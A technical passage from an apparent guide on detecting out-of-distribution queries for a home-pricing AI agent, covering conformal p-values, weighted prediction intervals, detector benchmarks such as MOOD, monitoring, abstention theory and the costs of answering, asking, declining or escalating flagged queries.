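The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the broker might have collected. For a single set of 199 homes, Bates and colleagues show that the true rate follows a Beta(2, 198) distribution, which has a mean of 1% but a 9% chance of exceeding 2%. With 1,999 homes, the standard deviation of the true rate falls from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter p-values, which hold for the builder's own calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. These need more data, because with 199 homes the smallest possible strict p-value is about 2.3%, so a 1% alarm would never fire. It takes about 460 homes before it can.

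The ordinary p-value also can't go below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases, so a 1% alarm needs at least 99 cases. With the 14 test records from PitchCraft, the proposal-writing system, the strictest possible alarm would be 6.7%.

A broker who runs three checks, each set to flag 1% of ordinary homes, will flag more than 1% of them overall, and up to 3%. It is simpler to put the three scores on a common scale, take the largest, and calibrate that single number.

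The calibration homes should also resemble the homes in the queries the agent will receive. Owners who ask for a price out of curiosity may have different homes from owners who sell. The detector needs only the inputs, not the prices, so the broker can calibrate it on past queries once someone has removed the obvious errors.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the agent receives 10,000 queries a month, of which 50 are OOD, and the detector catches 80% of those at a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 40 of the 50 OOD queries and about 100 of the 9,950 ordinary ones. Only 40 of the 140 alarms (29%) are real, because ordinary queries are so much more common. In general,

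share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of queries that are OOD, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false alarm rate. If 5% of the queries were OOD instead of 0.5%, 81% of the alarms would be real. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that a home is 99% certain to be unusual, and an agent should not tell a customer so.

With a stricter threshold, a larger share of alarms are real, but the detector misses more OOD queries. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 10 ordinary queries trigger the alarm. If the detector then catches 30 OOD queries instead of 40, three quarters of the alarms are real, but 20 OOD queries get an ordinary price instead of 10. The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which "Choosing between answering, warning, asking, declining and escalating" covers.

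When queries arrive in batches, as in an overnight revaluation of a portfolio, a builder can limit the share of false alarms among the flagged queries. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k queries with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the expected share of false alarms stays at or below q, again on average over calibration sets. Flagging 40 of 10,000 queries with q at 10% requires p-values of 0.0004 or less, and therefore at least 2,499 calibration homes. With 199 homes the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so the procedure would flag either at least 500 queries or none.

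### Prediction intervals that can decline

The broker can also use ranking to build a 95% prediction interval, by ranking the model's absolute errors on the 199 calibration homes and taking the 190th smallest (0.95 × 200). In the invented town this error is about $78,000, so the interval is the predicted price plus or minus $78,000. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) sets out the guarantee for such intervals. Averaged over ordinary queries and calibration sets, they contain the true price at least 95% of the time, and at most 95.5% with 199 homes, whatever the model.

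The guarantee does not extend to the 400 m² home. The straight line's interval for it would be $1,172,000 to $1,328,000, which is narrower than the one from standard theory and still far above the true price of $950,000. The method calculates one width from errors on ordinary homes alone and applies it to every home.

Tibshirani and colleagues adapt the method to queries that come from a different mix of homes. Each home x gets a weight w(x), which is how common such homes are among the queries divided by how common they are in the calibration data. The method then works out each home's share of the total weight, with the query included:

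share of home i = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The interval has to be wide enough to cover the errors of homes that hold 95% of the weight. Nobody knows the query's own error, so the method treats it as infinite. If the query holds more than 5% of the weight, the other homes hold less than 95%, and no finite interval is wide enough. The interval then runs from minus infinity to infinity, which amounts to declining to answer.

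For example, suppose only two of the 199 calibration homes are above 190 m², but a developer then builds an estate of large homes, and 20% of queries are now above that size. Each home above 190 m² gets a weight of about 20, and every other home about 0.8. A query for a large home has about 9% of the total weight, so its interval is infinite, while a query for a 120 m² home has 0.4% and gets a finite interval. With 199 calibration homes and 95% intervals, the method gives an infinite interval whenever a kind of home is more than about ten times as common among the queries as in the calibration data.

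Uneven weights also make the finite intervals less reliable. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 43 in this example, so the 199 homes provide about as much information as 43 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using a linear model and 90% intervals. On randomly chosen test cases, ordinary conformal intervals contained 90.2% of the true values. When they resampled the test cases so that certain input values became more common, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting restored it to 90.8% with exact weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. In practice a builder has to estimate the weights, for instance by training a classifier to tell queries from calibration homes and dividing its probability that a home is a query by its probability that it is not.

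Weighting corrects only for a changed mix of inputs. It assumes that the relation between inputs and price stays the same, so it gives no protection when the town's main employer closes and that relation changes. It also requires every kind of query to be possible in the calibration data, a condition restated in *KMM-CP* (2026), which develops the method further. Homes of 400 m² don't meet this condition in the invented town, so the method can justify only an infinite interval for them.

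Much harder tests are now available for tabular data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 interval methods on seven engineering datasets. Each dataset has three test sets: a random one, a "soft" shift that favours one end of a chosen variable but still overlaps the training data, and a "hard" shift. In five datasets, the hard shift lies wholly beyond the training range, with older concrete or faster ships, for example. In the other two, it is a new regime, such as an engine fault absent from the training data.

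On the random test sets, the conformal methods' 95% intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values in every dataset. Under the hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval averaged between 40% and 75%, and Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked. Only weighted conformal prediction could decline, by returning an infinite interval, and it did so for 85% of the hard-shift cases and for 98% in the five datasets with cases beyond the training range. It declined just as often with exact weights, so the cause was a lack of comparable calibration data, not poorly estimated weights. On the few concrete samples it did answer, its intervals contained only 67% of the true values. An infinite interval is a useful signal to decline, but a finite one for a query near the edge of the data still needs checking.

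### Hold-out tests

The broker can run a similar test without waiting for real OOD queries. The broker chooses a group of recorded homes that resembles the unusual queries the agent might receive, such as the largest tenth, all homes in one district, or the latest year's sales. The broker must remove these homes from the training data, the detector's data and the calibration set, then retrain the model and the detector and set the threshold again. The broker then submits the held-out homes as new queries, along with a random sample of ordinary homes that was also held out.

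Related records have to stay in the same set when calibration data is split. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting by deployment unit, which for homes would mean keeping all the flats in a building together. Otherwise, a test home can have a neighbour in another set and look more familiar than a new query would.

Testing only on a random split can hide the problem. TabPFN 2.5 had a median R² of 0.76 on Cheng and colleagues' highest-answer queries but scored 0.999 on random ones.

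The first thing to measure is detection. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common summary. The curve plots the share of OOD queries caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD query scores higher than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. The measure does not depend on any one threshold or on how rare OOD queries are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform in use. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, a 1% false alarm rate gives these results:

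| AUROC | Share of OOD queries caught | Caught out of 50 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.531 | 1.3% | fewer than 1 |
| 0.85 | 19% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 15 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.987 | about 80% | 40 |

The detector misses most of the cases at this threshold despite its AUROC of 0.90, so the broker should also report the share of held-out homes that trigger the alarm at the threshold the agent will use.

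Next, the broker sorts the test homes into bands by score and computes the average error in each. If the error does not rise with the score, the detector finds unusual homes but not the ones the model prices badly. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes between how unfamiliar an input is, how likely the model is to be wrong, and how reproducible the detector's verdict is. The broker can check reproducibility by refitting the detector on several random samples of the records and counting how many verdicts change. With only 100 sales, many borderline verdicts might change.

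The last measurement shows how the error changes with the answer rate, the share of queries that the system answers itself. The broker ranks the test homes by score and computes the error for the most familiar 50%, 80%, 90% and so on. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) defines the two quantities together and treats the error as infinite if the system answers nothing, so a builder cannot get a perfect result by escalating everything.

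A good alarm can look useless when judged by average error. Suppose the model misprices each of the month's 50 OOD homes by $300,000 and ordinary homes by $32,000 on average. Without an alarm, the average error is $33,300. With the alarm from the base-rate example, it is $32,300 at an answer rate of 98.6%, only 3% lower. But the number of customers who get a price that is off by $300,000 falls from 50 to 10. The broker should set a maximum acceptable error and count the answered queries whose errors exceed it.

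A hold-out test checks a model only as far out as the held-out data goes. Suppose the broker in the invented town holds out the ten largest of the 100 homes, those above about 158 m². A tree model trained on the rest values each of them at about $524,000 or less, although they are worth $568,000 on average and the largest is worth $650,000, so it fails the test. The straight line passes, since the price per extra square metre does not change until 200 m². That does not show the line is safe at 400 m², because the test went only 42 m² beyond the reduced training range, and the mansion is 200 m² beyond the full one.

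Tuning on ordinary data also doesn't prepare a model for such a test. Lawal and colleagues found that improvements on validation data from the training range predicted improvements under the soft shift but were almost unrelated to those under the hard shift (rank correlation 0.04). A builder who tunes the system on one held-out group should keep a different one for the final test.

### MOOD

Common detectors barely work on some regression models. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested them on graph neural networks that predict a physical property from a crystal's atoms and the links between them. They used five properties, including refractive index and stiffness, and four network designs. They also wrote 15 rules that each divide materials into two groups, such as oxides and non-oxides, or cubic and non-cubic crystals. They trained on the larger group and treated the smaller one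 as OOD. Removing splits with fewer than 50 materials in the smaller group left 264 settings, and they trained each network with three random seeds.

The 15 detectors scored the features in each network's last hidden layer, using nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, isolation forests and similar methods. The best detector, which measures the angle to the most similar training case, had a mean AUROC of 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings. The worst had a mean of 0.496, and every detector's median was within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified between 93% and 95% of the other.

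Yu and colleagues tested whether the hidden features differed at all between ordinary and OOD examples by training two classifiers, called probes, on labelled examples of both. Probes can't serve as real detectors because a builder has no labelled examples of future OOD inputs, but they indicate how well a detector could separate the two groups using those features. A linear probe had a mean AUROC of 0.543 and a small neural network 0.542.

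These averages combine two situations. For refractive index and shear stiffness, the linear probe averaged 0.60 and came close to 1 in some settings, so the networks had kept some of the difference between the two groups, which most detectors missed. For the other three properties, the probe averaged about 0.50, so the networks had discarded the difference, even where the groups' chemical compositions differed substantially in the input. For those three, the builder would need a network that keeps more of its input, since a better detector would not help. For refractive index and shear stiffness, there is less room for improvement than it first appears, because the best detector already reached 0.57 and 0.56.

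Abstaining on the flagged materials helped a little. Yu and colleagues rated eight detectors, using one of the three seeds, on a scale where 0 means abstaining at random and 1 means withholding the worst predictions first. The detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37, which suggests that a detector's score can be somewhat related to error even when it cannot separate the two groups.

Detection was also better where the predictions were worse. In 153 of the 264 settings, the network's average error was larger on the OOD group than on ordinary materials. In those settings, each doubling of the ratio between the two errors was associated with a rise of about 0.18 in the best detector's AUROC, and the ratio explained 45% of the variation in AUROC. A builder cannot use this to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating the ratio requires the true answers for the OOD group.

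In the remaining 111 settings, the network predicted the supposedly OOD group at least as well as the ordinary one. Many of the groups were therefore harmless, and some were hardly out of distribution. Yu and colleagues note that highly symmetric crystals lie near the centre of the training data. This makes the near-chance average less alarming but does not fully explain it. In a check with groups formed differently, the average error for refractive index rose by 48%, yet the two detectors tested still had AUROCs of only 0.502 and 0.509.

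### What carries over to pricing

MOOD's detectors used only hidden features, but a detector for an ordinary pricing model can score the original columns. Yu and colleagues did not test ensembles or detectors that score the raw inputs, so their results are not evidence against either.

The results apply more directly when a network prices homes from photographs, or when a builder measures distances inside a pretrained model such as TabPFN. These detectors commonly reach an AUROC above 0.85 with image classifiers, but the results also show that this is weak evidence that they will work with any regression model.

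There is less research on tabular data. *Wild-Tab* (2023), an early benchmark with three large regression datasets, called work on the subject scant. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) finds that most OOD research still concerns images and text, and that TableShift, a benchmark of 15 tabular tasks, covers only yes-or-no classification. Lawal and colleagues' study is closer to pricing, but it tests intervals rather than detectors, and none of its seven datasets contains prices.

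Some of its findings still help in choosing a score. Coverage fell most where the models' errors grew most (a rank correlation of 0.74). Ensembles ranked their errors roughly correctly but underestimated their size, so disagreement between networks may work as a detector score even where it fails as an interval. Tree-based intervals stopped changing beyond the training range, as expected from the mathematics. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the target's range. Their similarity function (the k in the formula for their predictions) was chosen on ordinary data, and that choice could raise or lower their coverage under the hard shift by up to 47 percentage points. For a builder with a particular price table, a hold-out test on that table is better evidence than any of these benchmarks.

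### Monitoring and recalibration

The false alarm rate stays at its intended level only while ordinary queries resemble the calibration homes. The number of alarms is the easiest figure to watch. If 140 a month is normal, chance alone will rarely push the count above about 165. A month with 250 means customers have changed or something has broken, such as a web form that now sends square feet. The normal level should come from the agent's first months of use, because the true false alarm rate for a single calibration set can easily be twice the intended 1%.

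Pooling all the p-values into one test is riskier. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, assumes the p-values are independent, but here they all depend on the same 199 homes. According to Bates and colleagues' formula for large samples, a Fisher test with an intended false alarm rate of 5% would raise a false alarm in about 41% of months with 10,000 queries. Bates and colleagues also give a correction that restores the intended rate.

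A change in the inputs is often harmless. If more owners of 100 m² flats start asking for prices, a sensitive test will detect the change even though the model prices such flats well. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for models like TabPFN that is designed to raise an alarm only for harmful changes. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to keep giving correct answers on a set of labelled ordinary cases while contradicting its own earlier answers on a new batch. When the batch is ordinary, these aims conflict, and the error on the labelled cases stays high. When the batch is unlike the training data, the model can change its answers there with less effect on the labelled cases, so the monitor raises an alarm if the error on those cases is unusually low.

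The builder first repeats the procedure on K ordinary batches to learn how much error is normal, which limits the false alarm rate to α + 1/(K + 1). With α at 5% and K at 99, the limit is 6%. On 14 datasets, the monitor matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. However, Nguyen and colleagues used known OOD data to choose some settings for those comparisons, and the false alarm guarantee does not cover settings chosen that way. The method works only for classification so far, so a pricing system could not use it without changes.

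To notice a change in prices, such as the one after the town's main employer closes, the broker has to compare predictions with sale prices as they come in. After the closure, the line is $80,000 too high, and the average of four sales has a standard error of $20,000, so even four sales would give strong evidence of the change. However, those sales may take months to complete. The broker should also record the predictions that the alarm withholds, because without them nobody can check whether the alarms were justified.

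What to do next depends on what has changed:

- If the model, the detector or the extraction of inputs changes, the old calibration scores no longer apply and the broker has to compute them again. This includes an update to the language model that fills in the inputs. In PitchCraft, a new version might score "pain severity" differently for the same call.
- If the customers have changed but the model still prices their homes well, the broker can set a new threshold using recent queries.
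- If prices have changed, the pricing model needs new data. Recalibrating only the interval would make it valid again on average, but at about ±$146,000 instead of ±$78,000, because it would have to allow for a known error of $80,000.

Recalibrating on recent queries is also risky, because they may include the cases that the alarm should catch. The 1% threshold is the second-highest of the 199 calibration scores, so two mansions in the calibration set are enough to let a slightly smaller mansion pass. If 0.5% of queries are OOD, a random set of 199 contains two or more of them about a quarter of the time. Somebody should inspect the highest-scoring homes before adding them to the set, and remove only those with errors or of a kind that the model was never meant to price. Removing ordinary homes because they score high would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

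When the market moves slowly, the broker can instead give recent sales more weight in the interval. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version of the method with fixed weights, which suits this purpose. Heavier weights on recent sales make the interval adapt faster, but they reduce the effective sample size, so the interval is less stable from month to month.

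## Choosing between answering, warning, asking, declining and escalating

When a check flags the 400 m² home as out of distribution, the agent still has to reply to the homeowner. It can ask a question, give a price with a warning, give a bound on the price, use another method, change the input, decline, or pass the query to a person. The best choice depends on why the query is unusual, how much harm a wrong price would do, and how soon the homeowner needs an answer.

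### The possible responses

Asking takes the least effort and suits a query that may contain a wrong entry. The question should state both possible readings in units the customer can check, such as "Is the home 400 m² (about 4,300 square feet) or 400 square feet (about 37 m²)?" Both sizes are outside the training range, so the reply identifies the right size but doesn't settle the price. Asking can also bring out facts the model has no field for. If the agent asks about recent damage, the owner of the burnt house can mention the fire. Asking fails when the customer confirms the entry without checking it or doesn't know the answer, like a buyer who copied the figure from an advertisement. The agent also can't ask during an overnight revaluation, because no customer is there to answer.

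If the customer confirms the unusual value, the agent can give the model's price with a warning that states the input, its training range and the likely direction of the error. For a home above 200 m², a tree model's price is probably too low, while a linear model's price is probably too high if the broker has reason to think that extra space is worth less in large homes. If the direction is unknown, the agent should say that the price could be too high or too low.

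A warning is enough for a home of 210 m², where the line's price is only $15,000 too high. At 400 m², a warning leaves the owner with a price that is $300,000 too high and no way to correct it. The next program or person may also copy the number into a contract without the warning.

A lower bound is less informative than a price estimate but can still be useful. If larger homes never sell for less than smaller ones, a 400 m² home is typically worth at least $650,000, the price of the largest homes on record. Individual prices scatter around the typical one, and the fitted line has some error at 200 m². Allowing for both, the broker can say with 95% confidence that this home would fetch at least about $580,000. This bound is enough for an owner who wants to know whether a sale would pay off a $500,000 mortgage, but not for one who has to set an asking price. It fails if large homes are hard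 to sell in this town or if this one is in poor repair.

The agent can also fall back on another method, such as comparable sales. Suppose three homes of 350 to 450 m² in a neighbouring town sold for an average of $2,400 per square metre. That suggests a price of $960,000 for the 400 m² home, which is very close to its true price. But if the comparable sales came from the hypothetical second town in the first section, where extra space keeps its value, the same method would give $1,250,000. The agent could not tell from the broker's own records which town was a fair comparison. It therefore needs separate evidence to support a fallback estimate, and should not use an unsupported guess from the language model as one.

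Clamping would replace the 400 with 200 before predicting. If the software does this silently, the owner asks about a 400 m² home but receives the price of a 200 m² home, $650,000, which is $300,000 too low. Clamping can also hide a wrong entry. When the 120 m² home is entered in square feet, the straight line predicts $3,926,000, which almost anyone would question. The clamped input gives $650,000, which looks ordinary even though the home is worth $410,000. Clamping does nothing for the 65 m² flat with six bedrooms, because both values are already in range.

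Clamping is still useful when an input is only slightly out of range. At 203 m², the clamped price is only $4,500 too low, far less than the usual scatter. Clamping also helps when an agent searches for the best inputs, as in the extension example. With the floor area capped at 200 m², the predicted gain from building beyond that is zero, so the agent has no reason to recommend it. In both cases the tool should return the original value and the value it used, and indicate that it changed the input. ("Building the check into the agent's tool" reports what agents do with that information.) Anyone who builds the tool with a tree model gets the effect of clamping without choosing it, and should disclose it in the same way.

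Declining, or abstaining, fits when nobody available could do better than the model, or when the service was never meant for such a property, such as a castle or an office block. The harm from declining is easy to overlook, because customers who leave do not appear in error statistics and may accept a worse estimate elsewhere. A refusal should therefore include the reason and a next step. Escalating fits when a person has the authority to decide and can get information that the model lacks, such as by visiting the home. It takes time and money, and it fails if the queue is too long or the reviewer simply approves the model's price. The section "Handing the query to a person" covers how well reviewers perform.

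### A good and a bad reply

A bad reply to the owner of the 400 m² home might read:

> Your home is worth $1,250,000. We are 95% confident that it would sell for between $1,141,000 and $1,359,000.

These figures come from the straight line, and the interval makes the answer look careful even though it does not contain the true price. Adding "estimates may be inaccurate, please consult a professional" would hardly help, because the same sentence appears under all 10,000 of the month's replies and so does not distinguish this home from one of 120 m².

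A better reply combines several of the responses:

> You entered a floor area of 400 m², which is about 4,300 square feet. Did you mean 400 square feet? If 400 m² is right, we can't give you a reliable price automatically, because the largest home in our records is 200 m². Homes of that size typically sell for about $650,000. We would expect yours to be worth more if it is in similar condition, but we can't tell from our records how much more. One of our valuers can compare it with sales of large homes in nearby towns and send you a price by Thursday. Until then, we advise against using $650,000 as an asking price. Would you like us to pass on your details to a valuer?

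The reply leaves out the $1,250,000 because an owner may remember the number and forget the caveats. It also doesn't claim that the model's price is wrong, because the agent can't know that. The agent can promise Thursday only if a valuer has agreed to it.

### When to abstain, in theory

The theory of abstention in regression compares the expected error of a prediction with the cost of giving none. Statisticians usually measure error by its square. Write f(x) for the model's price for home x, f*(x) for the typical price of such homes, and σ²(x) for the variance of individual prices around the typical one. Then

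expected squared error = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f*(x))²

If the penalty for abstaining is λ, the agent should abstain when the expected squared error is greater than λ. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, prove that the best possible system predicts f*(x), which makes the second term zero, and abstains when σ²(x) is above λ. With a higher λ, the system abstains less often and has a larger error on the queries it answers.

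In the invented town, σ is $40,000 for every home in the records, so σ² is 1.6 billion squared dollars. If the broker considers an abstention as bad as a $60,000 error, λ is 3.6 billion squared dollars, which is more than σ², so the system answers. Because the variance is the same for every recorded kind of home, the rule has the system answer for all of them or none.

Denis and his co-authors find λ hard to choose because a given value guarantees neither a particular error nor a particular rejection rate. They prefer to fix the share of queries that the system may reject. A builder first fits the pricing model, then a second model that predicts its squared errors. The builder runs the second model on a set of queries without known prices and sets the threshold so that, for example, 1.4% of them have predicted errors above it. The gap between the actual and target rejection rates shrinks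 like 1/√N, where N is the number of queries in that set.

A model often fits its training data too closely, so a second model trained on its training errors underestimates its errors on new data. *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen, 2023) compared methods on 69 tabular datasets, with XGBoost as the pricing model. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, the method of Denis and his co-authors came within 5 percentage points of its target answer rate only 8.8% of the time. Most of the other methods did so in roughly 90% of all experiments. At a target answer rate of 50%, methods that retrain the model on many random samples of the data cut the average squared error by about 45%, compared with 10.8% for Denis's method. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which counted a missed target as no improvement.

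Using house prices as an example, Pugnana and his co-authors also train a classifier to imitate the decision to reject, then calculate how much each input contributed to that decision. An agent could use this calculation to name the input that contributed most in its warning, although a range check also identifies a single extreme value.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, replace the rejection rate with a cost of abstaining, c(x), which they argue is easier to state. This cost can vary from query to query. A remote farm that takes a valuer half a day to visit would have a higher c(x) than a flat next to the office. The system abstains when σ²(x) is above c(x). Because nobody knows σ²(x), they train the pricing model together with a rejector, which incurs a penalty based on the squared error when it accepts a case and on c(x) when it rejects one.

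A fixed rejection rate is more practical for a broker whose only valuer can check 140 homes a month, and a fixed cost per rejection is more practical for one who pays outside valuers $60 per home. The drawback of a fixed rate is that the number of reviews doesn't rise with the number of OOD queries. If the broker resets the threshold each month to keep the rate at 1.4%, a month with 500 OOD queries still produces only 140 reviews.

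*Distributional regression with reject option* (Dombry and Zaoui, 2025) extends the fixed-rate rule to models that predict a whole distribution of prices. Its measure of spread is in dollars and equals σ/√π for a normal distribution. In the invented town that is about $22,600, which a broker can compare with a cost more easily than a variance of 1.6 billion squared dollars.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, replace the fixed cost of abstaining with the cost of a real alternative. The system can pass a query to one of several experts, who may be people or other models. Passing it to expert j costs

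αⱼ + the error of expert j's own answer

where αⱼ is that expert's fee. The best choice is the option with the lowest expected total, and a single expert with a constant total cost gives ordinary abstention. One version of the method works with an existing pricing model that the builder can't retrain. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, a longer treatment, tests the approach on data about aircraft noise, housing and concrete. That work (2025) reports that when deferring was free, the combined system made smaller errors than any individual expert, because each expert was good at different cases.

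### Confident errors outside the data

For the 400 m² home, σ² may still be 1.6 billion, but the straight line is $300,000 away from the typical price. The expected squared error is therefore 40,000² + 300,000², or 91.6 billion. This is about 25 times the λ of 3.6 billion, so the system should abstain. But a builder has no sales from which to estimate the 300,000² term. The usual procedure estimates only the variance, from errors on homes between 60 and 200 m², and gets about 1.6 billion for the 400 m² home as well, so the system answers as confidently as it does for a 120 m² home.

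This gap matters more to a pricing agent than the choice between a rate and a cost. A rule trained on past cases to choose an expert has the same weakness, because those cases don't show how any expert did on homes of this size.

Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, address part of the problem by taking into account how uncertain the variance estimate itself is. Their system answers only if the data give good evidence that the variance is below λ. With one input and a normal curve as the weighting function, the condition is

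estimated variance ≤ λ × (1 − z√(0.564/m))

Here m is the density of records at the query times the number of records times the bandwidth, or roughly the number of sales in a band one bandwidth wide around the query. If the builder accepts a 5% risk of wrongly answering, z is 1.645. With a bandwidth of 10 m², m is about 13 for a 120 m² home, so the system answers only if the estimated variance is below about two thirds of λ. At 170 m², m is about 3 and the limit is about a third of λ. At 190 m², m is around 1 and the limit is negative, so the system abstains whatever the estimated variance. It abstains on the 400 m² home for the same reason.

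The rule therefore also checks how dense the training data is near a query. This lowers its answer rate, because with only 100 sales it also rejects ordinary homes of 190 m². Noskov and colleagues tested the rule on aircraft-noise data after moving most of the cases with high values of one input into the test set. Stricter settings gave smaller errors at the same answer rate, but they could not reach high answer rates because they rejected cases in the region where training data was sparse.

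Abstaining when the prediction interval is wide is a popular but unreliable shortcut. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) tested it on 18 tabular datasets. Width was a fair guide to large errors in the predicted value, but it was worse than chance at identifying intervals that missed the true value, with an AUROC of 0.38. Wider intervals miss less often, so a system that rejects them discards many correct ones. A network that learned when to abstain while learning to predict reached an AUROC of 0.79.

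For each dataset, Rubi and Katz also examined the fifth of cases with the highest values of the input most closely related to the errors. In these cases, the abstention rate rose by a median of only 4.6 percentage points under the width rule, compared with 13 to 17 points using disagreement between networks and 19 under the learned rule. They acknowledge that they chose these groups knowing where the errors were. The models had also trained on data that included such cases, so this test is easier than one using a home larger than any on record. In the invented town, the width rule would do nothing, because the conformal interval has the same width for every home.

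Experiments with classifiers also found that abstention helps less as the data shifts further from the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geospatial data, measured how much accuracy improved when a model abstained on the 10% of inputs where it was least confident. The gain fell to zero as the shift grew, and became negative for the most overconfident models. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) used artificially corrupted photographs and cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital system. It found that abstention became worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones as the shift grew, and it recommends pairing abstention with better ranking or a check for shift.

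An agent therefore needs two scores, one for the expected error on familiar queries and one for how unfamiliar the query is. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves for classification that the best rule adds them together:

answer if expected error + μ × unfamiliarity ≤ λ

Unfamiliarity here means how much more likely the input is among OOD queries than among ordinary ones, and μ sets its weight. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that using two scores worked better than using one on all its image datasets, though OOD detection helped less when the unusual images resembled the ordinary ones.

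Setting μ requires an idea of what future OOD queries will look like. For this reason, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems built on language models, leaves distance out of its error estimate. A model that learns from a few examples that predictions far from the data are probably wrong will be right about some unfamiliar inputs and wrong about others. The method instead uses distance to decide which inputs face a stricter limit on estimated error. This is sensible if the error estimate is still informative for unfamiliar inputs. It is not informative for the 400 m² home, so a pricing agent should withhold the automatic price when the detector flags such a query, even if the estimated error is low.

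### What a month of alarms costs

We can work out the costs for the month in "Setting the alarm and testing it", which had 10,000 queries, 50 of them OOD, and 140 alarms that caught 40 of the 50. Suppose a review costs $60, and an OOD query costs the broker an average of $1,500 if the agent answers it automatically and $400 if a valuer reviews it. Reviewed queries still cost something because valuers also make mistakes on unusual homes. Both amounts are far smaller than the $300,000 pricing error because the broker only advises. When a home is overpriced, the broker mostly wastes money on marketing and sometimes loses the client.

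If p is the chance that a query is OOD, answering it automatically costs 1,500p on average and escalating it costs 60 + 400p. Escalation is cheaper when

p > 60 / (1,500 − 400) = 5.5%

Flagged queries have a p of 40/140, or 29%, and the other 9,860 have a p of about 0.1%, so the agent should escalate the flagged queries and answer the rest. The table gives the month's cost, excluding ordinary pricing errors.

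| Policy | Reviews | OOD queries answered automatically | OOD queries after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | $0 | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| Escalate flagged queries | $8,400 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $39,400 |
| Escalate everything | $600,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $620,000 |

Escalating the flagged queries nearly halves the cost, even though most of the alarms are false. Escalating every query costs more than eight times as much as having no alarm. These variations show how the advantage of escalating flagged queries depends on the assumptions.

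| Change in assumptions | Answer everything | Escalate flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter alarm: 10 false alarms, 30 of 50 caught | $75,000 | $44,400 |
| Weaker detector: 100 false alarms, 15 caught | $75,000 | $65,400 |
| Detector that guesses: 1% of all queries flagged | $75,000 | $80,450 |
| Only 5 OOD queries a month, 4 caught | $7,500 | $9,340 |
| A review costs $300 | $75,000 | $73,000 |
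| An OOD query still costs $1,300 after review | $75,000 | $75,400 |

The stricter alarm avoids 100 reviews but misses ten more OOD queries, so it is worse unless a review costs more than $110. Loosening the alarm to flag another 100 ordinary queries would pay only if it also caught at least six of the ten OOD queries the agent now misses. The last row matters because builders rarely measure how much of the loss review removes. If review removes only $200 of the $1,500 loss, the arrangement costs slightly more than it saves.

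The 29% chance is an average over all alarms. A 400 m² home is almost certainly OOD, while a 200 m² home whose score just crosses the threshold probably isn't. A broker with enough past alarms can estimate the chance separately for high and low scores and stop escalating alarms in groups where it is below 5.5%.

Asking the customer a question first can reduce the cost further. Suppose asking costs $2 per flagged query, and 15 of the 40 OOD queries turn out to be wrong entries that the customer corrects. The agent can then price those homes normally, and the total cost falls from $39,400 to about $32,800. A flagged query costs $429 on average if the agent answers it and $174 if a valuer reviews it, so declining is better than either only when the lost business is worth less than $174.

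When two kinds of reviewer are available, the broker can compare them as Mao and colleagues describe. Suppose a specialist surveyor charges $300 and reduces the remaining loss on an OOD query to $50. The expected total cost is $300 + $50p for the surveyor and $60 + $400p for the valuer, so the surveyor is worth the higher fee when p is above 69%. The broker should send the 400 m² home to the surveyor and most borderline alarms to the valuer.

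### Reversibility and deadlines

The $1,500 figure is based on the assumption that people can correct a bad price. An owner can lower an asking price that is too high, but a broker who has bought a home can't return it. If the agent makes binding offers and loses $300,000 on each OOD query it answers, the ten queries the alarm misses cost $3 million a month. Reviewing all 10,000 queries for $620,000 is then cheaper. With the other figures unchanged, full review is cheaper once the loss per OOD query is above about $60,000.

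Making the decision reversible may be cheaper. Suppose the broker makes every offer subject to an inspection that already precedes every purchase, and withdrawing a bad offer costs $2,000. The ten missed queries then cost $20,000, which brings the total cost of escalating only the flagged queries to $44,400. The condition must be in the offer itself, because a note in the agent's log would not let the broker withdraw.

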